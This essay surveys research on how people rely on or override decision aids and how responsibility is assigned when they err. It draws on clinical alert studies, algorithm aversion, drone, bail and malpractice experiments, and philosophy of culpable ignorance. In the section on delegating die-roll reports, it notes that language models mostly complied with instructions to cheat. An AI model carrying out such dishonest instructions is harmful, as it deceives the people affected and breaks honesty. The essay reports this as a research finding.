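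Doctors are somewhat selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of these alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients who break down the drugs slowest, compared with 39% for the intermediate group. Earlier use without trouble is some evidence that a drug is safe for a patient, though a higher dose or a longer course might still harm her.

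Hospitals can make alerts harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. But a hospital that makes every alert mandatory would also obstruct safe prescriptions.

There is little evidence about how much harm overrides cause. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harmful drug effects, and all five reported an increase after inappropriate overrides.

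### Distrust after a visible mistake

People may also abandon a system that is usually right because they have seen it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They used application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

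Some participants first saw 15 applicants with the true results and either the model's predictions, their own, or both. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

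Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route will probably dismiss the mistake, but if his GPS picks it, he may be reluctant to use the GPS again.

This reaction can be reasonable, because a software fault can recur whenever the same conditions do, while a person's mistake may happen only once. The Tyler hospital would have saved a life if it had distrusted its machine for longer after the first accident. But the model's mistakes in the experiments were ordinary errors in a difficult forecasting task, and participants who had seen both the model's predictions and their own had evidence that their own errors were worse.

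The experiments also made participants rely on either the model or themselves for all ten predictions, whereas the user of a decision aid can choose case by case. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

Other researchers found the opposite preference. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes 2019 work by Logg and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person, though they often had little or no idea how the algorithm worked. The paper adds that experts, who may have more confidence in their own judgement, tend to be more averse to algorithms.

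MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile these results. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and did not think the task required attention to individual circumstances. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. If this is right, many people would resist a risk score at sentencing, as Eric Loomis did when he objected that the court had judged him on data about groups.

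Across all kinds of task, the average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined consumer experiments with 76,142 participants in total and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be more favourable than a random response to the alternative about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. These reviews mostly concern what people prefer, so they do not show how often a doctor or judge wrongly rejects a particular output.

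### How both mistakes can share a cause

In these reviews, whether people follow a system's output depends on how capable they think the system is. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research that attributes aversion to people's difficulty in understanding how an algorithm reaches its output. But Logg's participants followed algorithms they did not understand, so opacity does not affect everyone in the same way. When people cannot see how a system works, they rely on a general impression of it, which may be too favourable or too harsh.

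People can respond wrongly to a system's output even when they know how accurate it is on average. A doctor who cannot recognise the mistakes of a usually accurate aid does best to accept every output, but she will appear to show automation bias whenever the aid is wrong. Similarly, if 98% of alarms are false and a user cannot tell which are real, she will make the fewest mistakes by dismissing all of them, but she will look negligent whenever an alarm is real. Both lack information about how reliable each particular output is.

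Suppose a quick blood test could divide the 5,094 alarms in the earlier example into two groups. One has 500 alarms, of which 90 (18%) are real, and the other has 4,594, of which 9 are real. The user could investigate only the first group and find 90 of the 100 dangerous events with about a tenth of the work. The German pharmacists used potassium levels similarly. In Tyler, a working camera in the treatment room could have shown the operator that this pause was different from the others.

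## How decision aids change who feels responsible and who is blamed

A doctor who follows a computer's wrong recommendation may be responsible for her patient's injury without feeling responsible, because she sees the decision as the computer's. A court may also blame a doctor for an injury she could not have foreseen. Whether she is responsible depends on conditions such as knowledge and control, not on whether she feels responsible or others blame her. Researchers can use questionnaires to measure those feelings and that blame, but not to determine whether anyone was responsible.

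Feeling responsible, being blamed and being responsible do not always go together, even when no computer is involved. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) describes an attentive driver who kills a pedestrian who suddenly ran into the road. The driver may blame himself although he did nothing wrong. People may also blame an operator for an accident she did not fully control, which Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone.

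### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", something that puts psychological distance between a person and the harm she causes. The buffer can be a device or procedure, such as a screen or an automated recommendation. It makes it easier for people to suspend their own moral standards in order to do something reprehensible, which the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement.

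Some of the distance is physical. An officer can launch a missile at a target over 1,000 miles away and never see the people it kills. Cummings compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. By her account, 70% refused when they could see that person, but only 35% when he was out of sight. Distance made the pain less vivid, but participants in both situations believed that the shocks hurt, so distance gave them no excuse under the knowledge condition.

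Users may also come to see the computer as the decision maker. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, which hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended using it only for consultation. But if it is usually right and the staff are overworked, they may start to follow it by default, and a doctor can then tell herself that the computer turned off the life support. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

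This argument relies on an analogy, but Milgram's participants were obeying a person, not weighing a computer's advice. The students may have blamed the computer without blaming its user any less, since people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide. A judge who reads a risk score has the defendant in front of her, so physical distance is not the problem in her case.

Cummings opens with the USS Vincennes, but her account suggests that the crew's problem was a lack of knowledge. Investigators found no fault in the ship's software or hardware. The display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, and the crew thought the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing away. They could have made this mistake while feeling fully responsible for the decision to fire.

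If moral buffers exist, they could make people careless. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer omission and commission errors. But accountability had no clear effect on the professional pilots mentioned earlier.

### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. They analysed the answers of 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In every video the drone had a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what to do. The screen listed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the participant's group, the software greyed out none, two, four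 or five of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

In the first nine videos the software always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one before they answered questions about responsibility. They rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

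Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the latter three groups. Participants with one action also felt less causally involved and less knowledgeable, based on questions such as whether they could have prevented or foreseen the crash. The software could apparently remove most of the choices without making people feel less responsible, as long as at least two remained.

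The group with one action also chose most accurately, but the design almost guaranteed this. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, explains that accuracy was counted over the first nine videos, in which the one action offered to this group always worked. These participants could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups, perhaps because the wrong actions left on the screen were the ones people in an earlier study had chosen most often. The companion paper also found that participants with one action considered the task less meaningful than those with two or six did, and that the difference grew in later rounds.

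In the last video, no participant could have saved the drone. Participants with six actions had no more control over the outcome than those with one, but they felt more responsible because they appeared to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. Their results suggest that adding a second button that does nothing useful might keep an operator feeling responsible for outcomes she cannot change.

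It is less clear whether participants with one action shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section confirms this for the developer but reports a statistically significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions.

The experiment had no real stakes, and the participants were probably not experienced drone operators. The groups with two or four actions were closer to ordinary users of decision aids than the group with one, because people who use decision aids still have a decision to make. On this evidence, an operator who can only approve the software's choice is likely to feel less responsible, but a judge or doctor who can still choose may not.

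### Leaving the dishonest step to a machine

People sometimes want distance from what they are doing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

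| How the participant reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example reports for the program to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing a rule that turns every 1 into a 6.

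The 15% figure calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the "accuracy" end, counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, so some of the difference may come from the dial's layout. But honesty also fell when participants wrote explicit rules, which don't have this problem.

Ignorance does not explain these results well, because the program could raise profits only by misreporting rolls. When the researchers asked a separate group what programs trained on each set of examples would do, the most common predictions were accurate. A participant who chose "maximize profit" may not have known which rolls the program would change, but she had good reason to expect false reports. Under the knowledge condition, that is enough to make her responsible for them.

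The results are consistent with people wanting to avoid saying what they want, which is slightly different from wanting not to know. Researchers could test whether people want not to know by offering them a preview of the program's reports and counting how many decline to look. These studies did not do that, and the participants' answers about their moral emotions had no clear interpretation. Participants may have wanted to deceive themselves, or only to have something to say if anyone asked.

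The vagueness of instructions seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine receives them. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that participants asked for more of it from the machine. Many people refused to cheat fully when told to, even though refusing lost them money. Such a refusal also makes the person who gave the instructions face what they asked for. The language models, since replaced by newer ones, mostly complied.

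*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people behave better in a game where players must contribute enough together to avoid a shared loss. It also cites work by Hamman and colleagues in which people who delegated to other humans tended to pick whoever would donate least.

A decision aid gives its answer before the person decides, but somebody has to choose what the aid should aim for. A manager might ask a hiring system to rank applicants by how long they will stay, suspecting that it will rank young women lower. If he follows the ranking, he has discriminated without telling the system to. Unlike Herbert, who had good reason to trust his system, he could not claim he didn't know.

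### Who people blame for bad bail advice

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied how ordinary people assign responsibility for bail decisions. In the first of two experiments, 200 Americans each read eight cases based on real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. In every case, a human judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge on whether to grant bail. Participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended and then rated the adviser's responsibility in eight senses, including blame, the duty to pay compensation and the duty to justify the advice.

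Participants blamed the AI and the human adviser about equally, and neither very much. They were more willing to say that the human had the authority, skills and duty to carry out the task than that the AI did. Of the eight senses of responsibility, they agreed most strongly that an adviser should justify its advice, and they expected this only slightly less of the AI than of the human. In a second experiment, 194 participants considered a hypothetical AI that made bail decisions itself, and again blamed it about as much as a human.

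Participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser, so their answers cannot show whether a judge who follows a computer gets less blame than one who follows a colleague. In the drone experiment, participants rated the user, the AI and its developer, and those who had a choice spread responsibility among all three. But they had taken part in the crash they were rating, so they were not neutral observers.

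It is also unclear whether people who blame a program think it has done something morally wrong or blame it as they would blame faulty brakes for a car crash. Philosophers mostly reserve moral blame for beings that can understand what they are doing, which excludes a calculation like COMPAS's.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Medical experiments are more directly about the person who makes the decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

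*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. The doctors are especially relevant because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while lay juries usually decide American malpractice cases that go to trial. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

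| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' rating of the nonstandard dose that the AI advised. This must be a misprint on a seven-point scale, and 6.07 fits the paper's other statistics.)

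The effect of the AI's advice is clearest when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. In the first experiment, in 2020, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. In the American sample from 2023, it raised the rating by only 0.42 points. The effect was significant only for the standard dose among the German public, and only for the nonstandard dose among German doctors. The AI's support therefore seems to improve a doctor's rating, though by less than the first experiment suggested.

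Legal scholars had worried that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would expose themselves to lawsuits. In the later samples, participants rated a doctor who received such advice about equally reasonable whether she accepted or rejected it. Nearly all the averages in the table are above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find the doctors' decisions reasonable even though every patient came to harm.

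Radiologists may face a similar problem when they disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises the research team's earlier findings that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and that telling jurors the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability. The second finding makes sense because jurors who do not know how often an AI's flags are false may think the radiologist ignored a plain warning.

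The order of work can also affect who is blamed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, in which an AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly judged the scan normal. Some jurors read that he had interpreted the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and others that he had interpreted it both before and after. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal that interviewed the study's author Michael Bernstein, jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had interpreted the scan only once. The second interpretation did not help the patient, but jurors may reasonably have taken it as a sign of care. AJMC's news report adds that nobody yet knows whether interpreting the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

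### What ratings of blame can show

These ratings help predict how people will react. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that both sides bargain with the likely verdict in mind. A doctor who expects jurors to punish her for rejecting an AI's advice has a reason to accept it even when she has doubts. She should still reject it if she is confident that following it would hurt the patient, because avoiding the injury matters more than having a defence afterwards.

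Real trials may turn out differently. Jurors hear experts from both sides, whereas participants in the cancer experiments read a short description and gave a rating on their own. The participants also judged whether a decision was reasonable by a legal standard, which is not quite the same as whether the doctor deserved moral blame.

A doctor is not responsible just because most participants say she is. They knew that the treatment had harmed the patient, but she had to decide before the outcome was known. When she rejected the AI's advice and the patient was harmed, the advice seemed right in hindsight. Under the knowledge condition, her responsibility depends on how much reason she had to trust the AI at the time. The cancer experiments varied the advice and the decision, but not what the doctor knew about the system's reliability. Researchers could test whether people care about this by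 telling some participants that she had seen the system fail on similar patients, and others that she had no reason to doubt it.

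## When not knowing excuses the user of a decision aid

A judge or doctor who acts on a decision aid's wrong output usually does not know it is wrong. The philosopher Ronald Milo proposed two tests for whether ignorance excuses a harmful act, and *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) applies them to people who rely on computers. Given her ignorance, the person must have been unable to avoid the act, and it must be unreasonable to expect her to have avoided the ignorance. Philosophers disagree about how often users of decision aids pass both tests.

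### Herbert's excuse

Baum and colleagues think that Herbert, the personnel manager who rejected April on the advice of a biased hiring system, passes both. He had good reason to trust the system's accreditation, so he was in no position to know that he was discriminating against her.

Herbert could no longer cite the accreditation as an excuse if he had watched the system reject one well-qualified Black woman after another. Baum and colleagues also consider a manager who misses the signs of bias because he has never learned that software can discriminate. He may have an excuse, but whoever should have made sure he was competent to use the system may not.

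In their other version of the story, Herbert has already shortlisted April when the system leaves her off its list, and he cannot tell which of them is wrong. Baum and colleagues think he is even worse off here, because he cannot pursue his own goals. If he wants the best candidate, he does not know whether to keep April or drop her, and he would have the same problem if he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable. They conclude that he is not directly responsible for either decision.

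They conclude from this that anyone who puts a person in charge of a system that does not explain its output faces a dilemma. If the person agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of her own, the advice is pointless because it changes nothing. If she disagrees and her reasons are not conclusive, the advice could improve her decision, but she can no longer tell what she is doing, so she cannot bear the responsibility she was involved to bear. They propose a system that gives its reasons.

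The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because agreement can be useful. Suppose Herbert judges 70% of applicants correctly and the system 80%, each answers only yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right for 56% of applicants and both wrong for 6%, so when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. Herbert can accept those answers and spend his time on the other 38% of applicants. But if the system learned from Herbert's past decisions, it probably shares his mistakes, and its agreement is much weaker evidence that he is right.

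The second half of the argument assumes that Herbert has to settle the disagreement using only what he already knows. In many offices he could interview April, or ask a colleague to read her application without seeing either ranking. The argument applies best to users who have no time to do either.

### Epistemic enslavement

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that people who work with computers may find that "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp" (*Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*). They can do more than before, but they may no longer be able to think for themselves about whether what they do is right, or explain it to others.

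His argument, which Rooksby sets out in detail, concerns users who depend on a system and work under conditions that prevent them from checking it. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert if she has good reason to believe what the expert says but cannot assess it herself. John Hardwig, who introduced the idea, depends in this way on physicists for his belief in the theory of relativity. Van den Hoven says that a user works in an "epistemic niche" if four conditions hold:

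- Nobody can monitor everything the computers are doing.
- The user must make a decision, has very little time, and cannot get expert help from outside.
- The system may contain errors, such as programming mistakes or a flawed model of the world.
- As a result, she cannot question the system in the way people normally question experts to find out whether they are reliable.

Van den Hoven calls a user who depends on a system and works in such a niche epistemically enslaved. She does not know the grounds for what she believes, so she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to anyone else. He regards both abilities as part of being an autonomous moral person. He concludes that she is not morally responsible if the system makes an error and her action causes a disaster.

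Rooksby objects that enslavement in this sense is very common. People rely on mechanics and builders whose work they cannot check and who sometimes make mistakes. Under a little time pressure, their customers are enslaved too. If van den Hoven were right, people would be responsible for much less than we ordinarily think. This objection is not decisive, since a driver whose newly repaired brakes fail usually does have an excuse. But it suggests that the excuse has little to do with computers in particular.

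Rooksby's more important objection is that enslaved users can still think and choose. Van den Hoven argues that people cannot choose their beliefs and that training makes users take the system's output as accurate, so they are compelled to believe it. Rooksby describes an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading towards a runway that her computer shows as clear. The controller may believe her eyes and still act on the computer's information, because it is generally more reliable than she is. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would say that she accepts that the runway is clear, meaning she decides to reason as if it were, without believing it. If there is a crash, she can argue that deferring to the computer was rational, but not that she had no choice.

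The controller's decision would be hard to defend. Holding a plane for a minute does far less harm than a collision, so she should treat the runway as occupied if she has any real doubt. But the example shows that someone who relies on a computer under pressure can still doubt it.

Users often also choose how to act on the information. French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car after their computer wrongly identified it as stolen. Perhaps they could not have known that the computer was wrong. But it did not recommend shooting, and Rooksby assumes that the officers had less deadly options. She argues that they are answerable for the shooting even if they are not responsible for their false belief, but leaves open whether they deserve blame. The case for blame seems strong, because shooting the driver would have been hard to justify even if he had stolen the car.

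Rooksby accepts that some users have an excuse, particularly those who receive an order from the system and have no reasonable alternative to following it. For such cases, *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) goes further, arguing that a clinician who cannot assess a system's output on the spot may be morally obliged to follow it, because she could not justify the risk of departing from it. She would then need no excuse, since following the system would be the right decision even if it turned out badly.

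This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a doctor who cannot recognise an accurate aid's mistakes does best to accept every output. The same exception applies when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

### The duty to make harm avoidable

Van den Hoven argues that people who take on a task also take on a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that conditions allow them to do it without causing harm. He therefore does not think that enslavement alone decides whether they are excused. A controller who has no time to check her screen while a plane is landing may have had time the month before to report that it sometimes froze. If she said nothing, her inability to check the screen during the landing is at best a partial excuse.

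Rooksby thinks this asks too much of individual employees. She accepts that people should make sure they are personally able to do their work. For example, a man who plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat for his dog should keep his Saturdays free and find out which bus to take. But employees who rely on a large information system cannot test it for programming errors, since even its designers cannot guarantee that it has none. If they hired an expert to test it, they could not judge the expert's report. Some of their information also comes from their superiors, so a duty to verify everything would require junior employees to find out whether their bosses were lying.

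Rooksby therefore assigns the duty to check the system to the organisation as a whole, which can give the work to people with the time and training for it. Individual users have smaller duties to think about how the system behaves and report anything odd, which they can do in quieter hours because hardly anyone works under extreme time pressure all day. Organisations need to give users somewhere to send these reports, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints centre.

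On this view, Herbert does not have to audit the hiring software, but he could ask whether anyone in the company has compared how it treats Black and white applicants with similar qualifications. If he never asks, his excuse depends on whether he had any reason to ask.

### Whether a good track record is enough

A user may not need to understand a system if she knows how often it has been right. Baum and colleagues concede that knowing this would help Herbert if the system's record of being right differed from his own.

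Even a small difference in accuracy can matter. Suppose Herbert and the system have each decided whether to shortlist the same 1,000 applicants, and the system was right 820 times and Herbert 800. Whenever they agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so the system's lead of 20 comes entirely from their disagreements. If they disagreed 100 times, the system was right in 60 of them and Herbert in 40. Herbert therefore has a reason to follow the system the next time they disagree, even if he knows nothing about how it works.

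However, the total can conceal bias. The 100 disagreements might have gone like this:

| Applicants | Disagreements | System was right | Herbert was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If Herbert knows only the total, he will follow the system and reject April. This decision is not arbitrary, but it is probably wrong, because the system was wrong in eight out of ten disagreements about Black women. If he had the whole table, he would overrule the system about Black women and follow it about everyone else. He would then be right in 66 of the 100 cases.

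Few managers could get such a table. Baum and colleagues note that developers often have no data on protected characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test a system for bias based on them. Herbert also rarely learns how well the applicants he rejected would have done.

A system's good track record can make it reasonable to follow a particular recommendation, even though the record doesn't show what is wrong with that recommendation. If Herbert relies on the best figures anyone could have given him, he has done nothing wrong in trusting the system. He still cannot tell that he is discriminating against April, and she still has nobody to blame.

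### Whether it is reckless to use a tool one does not understand

A reckless person knows about a risk and takes it without good enough reason. Users who know they do not understand a system might therefore seem reckless whenever they rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic condition describes an argument by the philosopher Guerrero that supports part of this. He argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if she is not at fault for being unsure. On his view, people should hold back when they do not know what harm they might do.

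But a person can use a tool safely without understanding it, like the nurse with the thermometer mentioned earlier. And an engineer who knows exactly why an infusion pump sticks would still be reckless to connect a patient to it. Lack of understanding matters mainly when the user also lacks other evidence about how often the tool is wrong and what happens when it is.

Holding back also requires a safer option. A judge at a bail hearing must decide whether to release the defendant. If she ignores a risk score because she does not understand it, she must rely on her own judgement, which may be worse. Guerrero's principle gives her a reason to compare the harm each possible mistake would do, but no general reason to ignore the score.

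When Herbert and the system disagree about April, his safer option is to keep her. The system recommends three people for the next stage, but he could probably interview four. If he wrongly keeps April, he wastes an hour or two, whereas if he wrongly drops her, he may be discriminating against her and the company may lose a good manager. He should therefore keep her even if he thinks that he and the system are equally likely to be right. The choice is not arbitrary, contrary to what Baum and colleagues claim, and he can make it without any explanation from the system.

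Baum and colleagues say that Herbert knows less about what he is doing in this version of the story than in the first. But his excuse is weaker. In the first version, he had no reason to suspect the system. Here he knows that such systems can have hidden biases, has good reasons to think well of April, and can easily avoid the risk. If he drops her anyway, he knowingly risks wronging her.

This reasoning cannot help him at the end of the process, when there is one job and giving it to April means refusing someone else. He may wrong either of them, and if he has no further evidence, their positions are much closer to equal.

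### Whether the ignorance was itself a fault

Milo's second test is whether the person could reasonably be expected to have avoided her ignorance. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if she is culpable for the ignorance. He applies this to moral as well as factual ignorance.

Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have used this principle to argue that blame must always trace back to a wrong done knowingly. John, who pressed the treadmill button because he took it for a light switch, is to blame for Mary's injury only if he is to blame for not knowing what the button did. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something he did that caused it, such as throwing away the booklet that explained the controls. If he threw it away without realising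 that he ought to read it, he was acting from ignorance then too, and we have to ask what caused that ignorance. John is to blame only if, at some point in this chain, he knew that he was doing wrong and did it anyway, which philosophers call akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement.

People seldom find such a moment, or even look for one, before they blame someone. Rosen goes further and argues that we can never be confident that one occurred, because we know too little about other people's minds and even our own. If so, we should never be confident in blaming anyone. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, considers this last step the weakest. He gives the example of eating a large bowl of ice cream when he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol level. The guilt people sometimes feel while doing something is good evidence that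 they know it is wrong.

The rest of the argument is harder to dismiss, because it starts from something most people accept. Suppose a supplement to a medical journal describes a side effect, and a nurse accidentally throws the supplement away before the doctor sees it. The doctor ought to have known about the side effect, but it would be unfair to blame her for not knowing.

FitzPatrick agrees that ignorance excuses people when it is not their fault, but he thinks it can be their fault even if they never knowingly did wrong. In his view, this depends on what they could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid or remedy the ignorance. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. Potter is intelligent and has often heard criticism of his views, but he dismisses it out of arrogance and laziness. He knows how to check claims carefully, since as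 an investor he would never rely on a single firm of analysts with an interest in the outcome, but he never checks his moral views this way. FitzPatrick thinks this makes Potter culpable, although he never acted against his better judgement.

Neil Levy replies that this is unfair to Potter. Potter sincerely believes the criticism is worthless, so from his own point of view he has no reason to examine it. It is unreasonable to expect people to act on reasons they cannot see.

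Levy's reply is less persuasive when applied to most users of decision aids. A doctor can see why she should find out how often a diagnostic system is wrong without changing her moral outlook, because she already expects this kind of information about drugs and blood tests. If the error rate was easy to find and she did not look, she had a reason to look by her own standards.

Other philosophers reject the demand for a knowing fault on different grounds. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that this demand relies on too narrow an idea of the control needed for responsibility. On the type of view he defends, it can be enough that a person was capable of becoming aware of what she missed. Attributionists hold people culpable whenever their ignorance results from a lack of moral concern, as Wieland (2020) explains in *Ethics of ignorance*.

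Zimmerman's version also requires the person to be consciously thinking that her act is wrong when she does it. This would excuse a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy, forgets it for a moment and feeds the child the wrong food. It would also let people escape blame by keeping their minds off what they are doing. For these reasons, many philosophers think that a belief can be enough even if the person isn't consciously considering it at the time.

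Both sides can condemn a manager who refuses to read an audit of his hiring system so he can later say he did not know. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance. Such a manager usually realises he is avoiding something he ought to find out, so he is at fault even by Rosen's standard.

### The computer worm

What people can reasonably be expected to know also depends on how familiar a technology is. In a 1990 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, Friedman describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, on the Internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and got out of control. This was probably the worm that Robert T. Morris, a computer science student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988, according to the magazine column *Programmer's Bookshelf*.

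Nobody today would accept the excuse that the programmer had not expected his worm to spread so fast, because people have had decades of experience with worms and viruses. But worms were fairly new when he wrote his. Friedman asks whether the programmer was negligent if he did not anticipate the result, and whether a whole profession's inexperience should affect what counts as negligence.

Not knowing should excuse the user of a decision aid, at least to some extent. If negligence means failing to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, then whether someone was negligent depends on what a reasonable person could have known at the time. In 1988, for example, even a careful programmer might have misjudged how fast a worm would copy itself.

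However, inexperience does not excuse every mistake with a new technology. The programmer knew that his program would copy itself and that he was releasing it on a network other people used. Even without predicting its exact speed, he could have seen that he might lose control of it. Someone who knows that nobody has much experience with a technology has a special reason to be careful, for example by testing it first on a few computers disconnected from the network. Under Guerrero's principle, the programmer could be blameworthy for skipping such a precaution even if his ignorance of the worm's speed was innocent.

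The same is true of decision aids. When Judge Babler sentenced Paul Zilly in 2013, ProPublica had not yet published its figures on COMPAS and Wisconsin's Supreme Court had not yet required any warnings. A judge who makes the same mistake today has less of an excuse. But even in 2013, a judge could have known that he was using an unfamiliar tool to help decide how long to imprison someone.

### A judge who reads a high score

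Suppose a judge in Wisconsin reads that COMPAS rated a defendant at high risk of violence. She takes this to mean that he will probably be violent and adds a year to his sentence. Most of the tool's predictions of violence in Broward County were wrong, so her belief may well be false.

The sentencing judge cannot inspect the formula, but she is not epistemically enslaved, because she can postpone the sentencing or ask for an expert witness, as Zilly's lawyer did on appeal. A judge with a few minutes for each bail hearing is closer to van den Hoven's description. COMPAS also gives a rating, not a sentence, so the judge, like the French police officers, would have to decide how to act even if the rating were correct.

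She also cannot appeal to a good track record if nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin. Results from other states give her some reason to think that people with high scores are more dangerous than people with low ones, but they do not show how dangerous this defendant is or justify any particular addition to his sentence.

Suppose the report contains no written warning. On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, the judge is blameless if she sincerely thought she understood the score, unless she earlier did something she knew was wrong, such as skipping training she knew she needed. On FitzPatrick's view, her blame depends on what she could reasonably have been expected to find out. Judges regularly ask expert witnesses what their findings mean and how reliable they are, so she knew what questions to ask. She could also have looked up the rating in Northpointe's guide, so she is probably culpable for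 her mistake. An attributionist would want to know why she did not ask, since she might have overlooked the question on a busy day or might not have cared what happened to the defendant.

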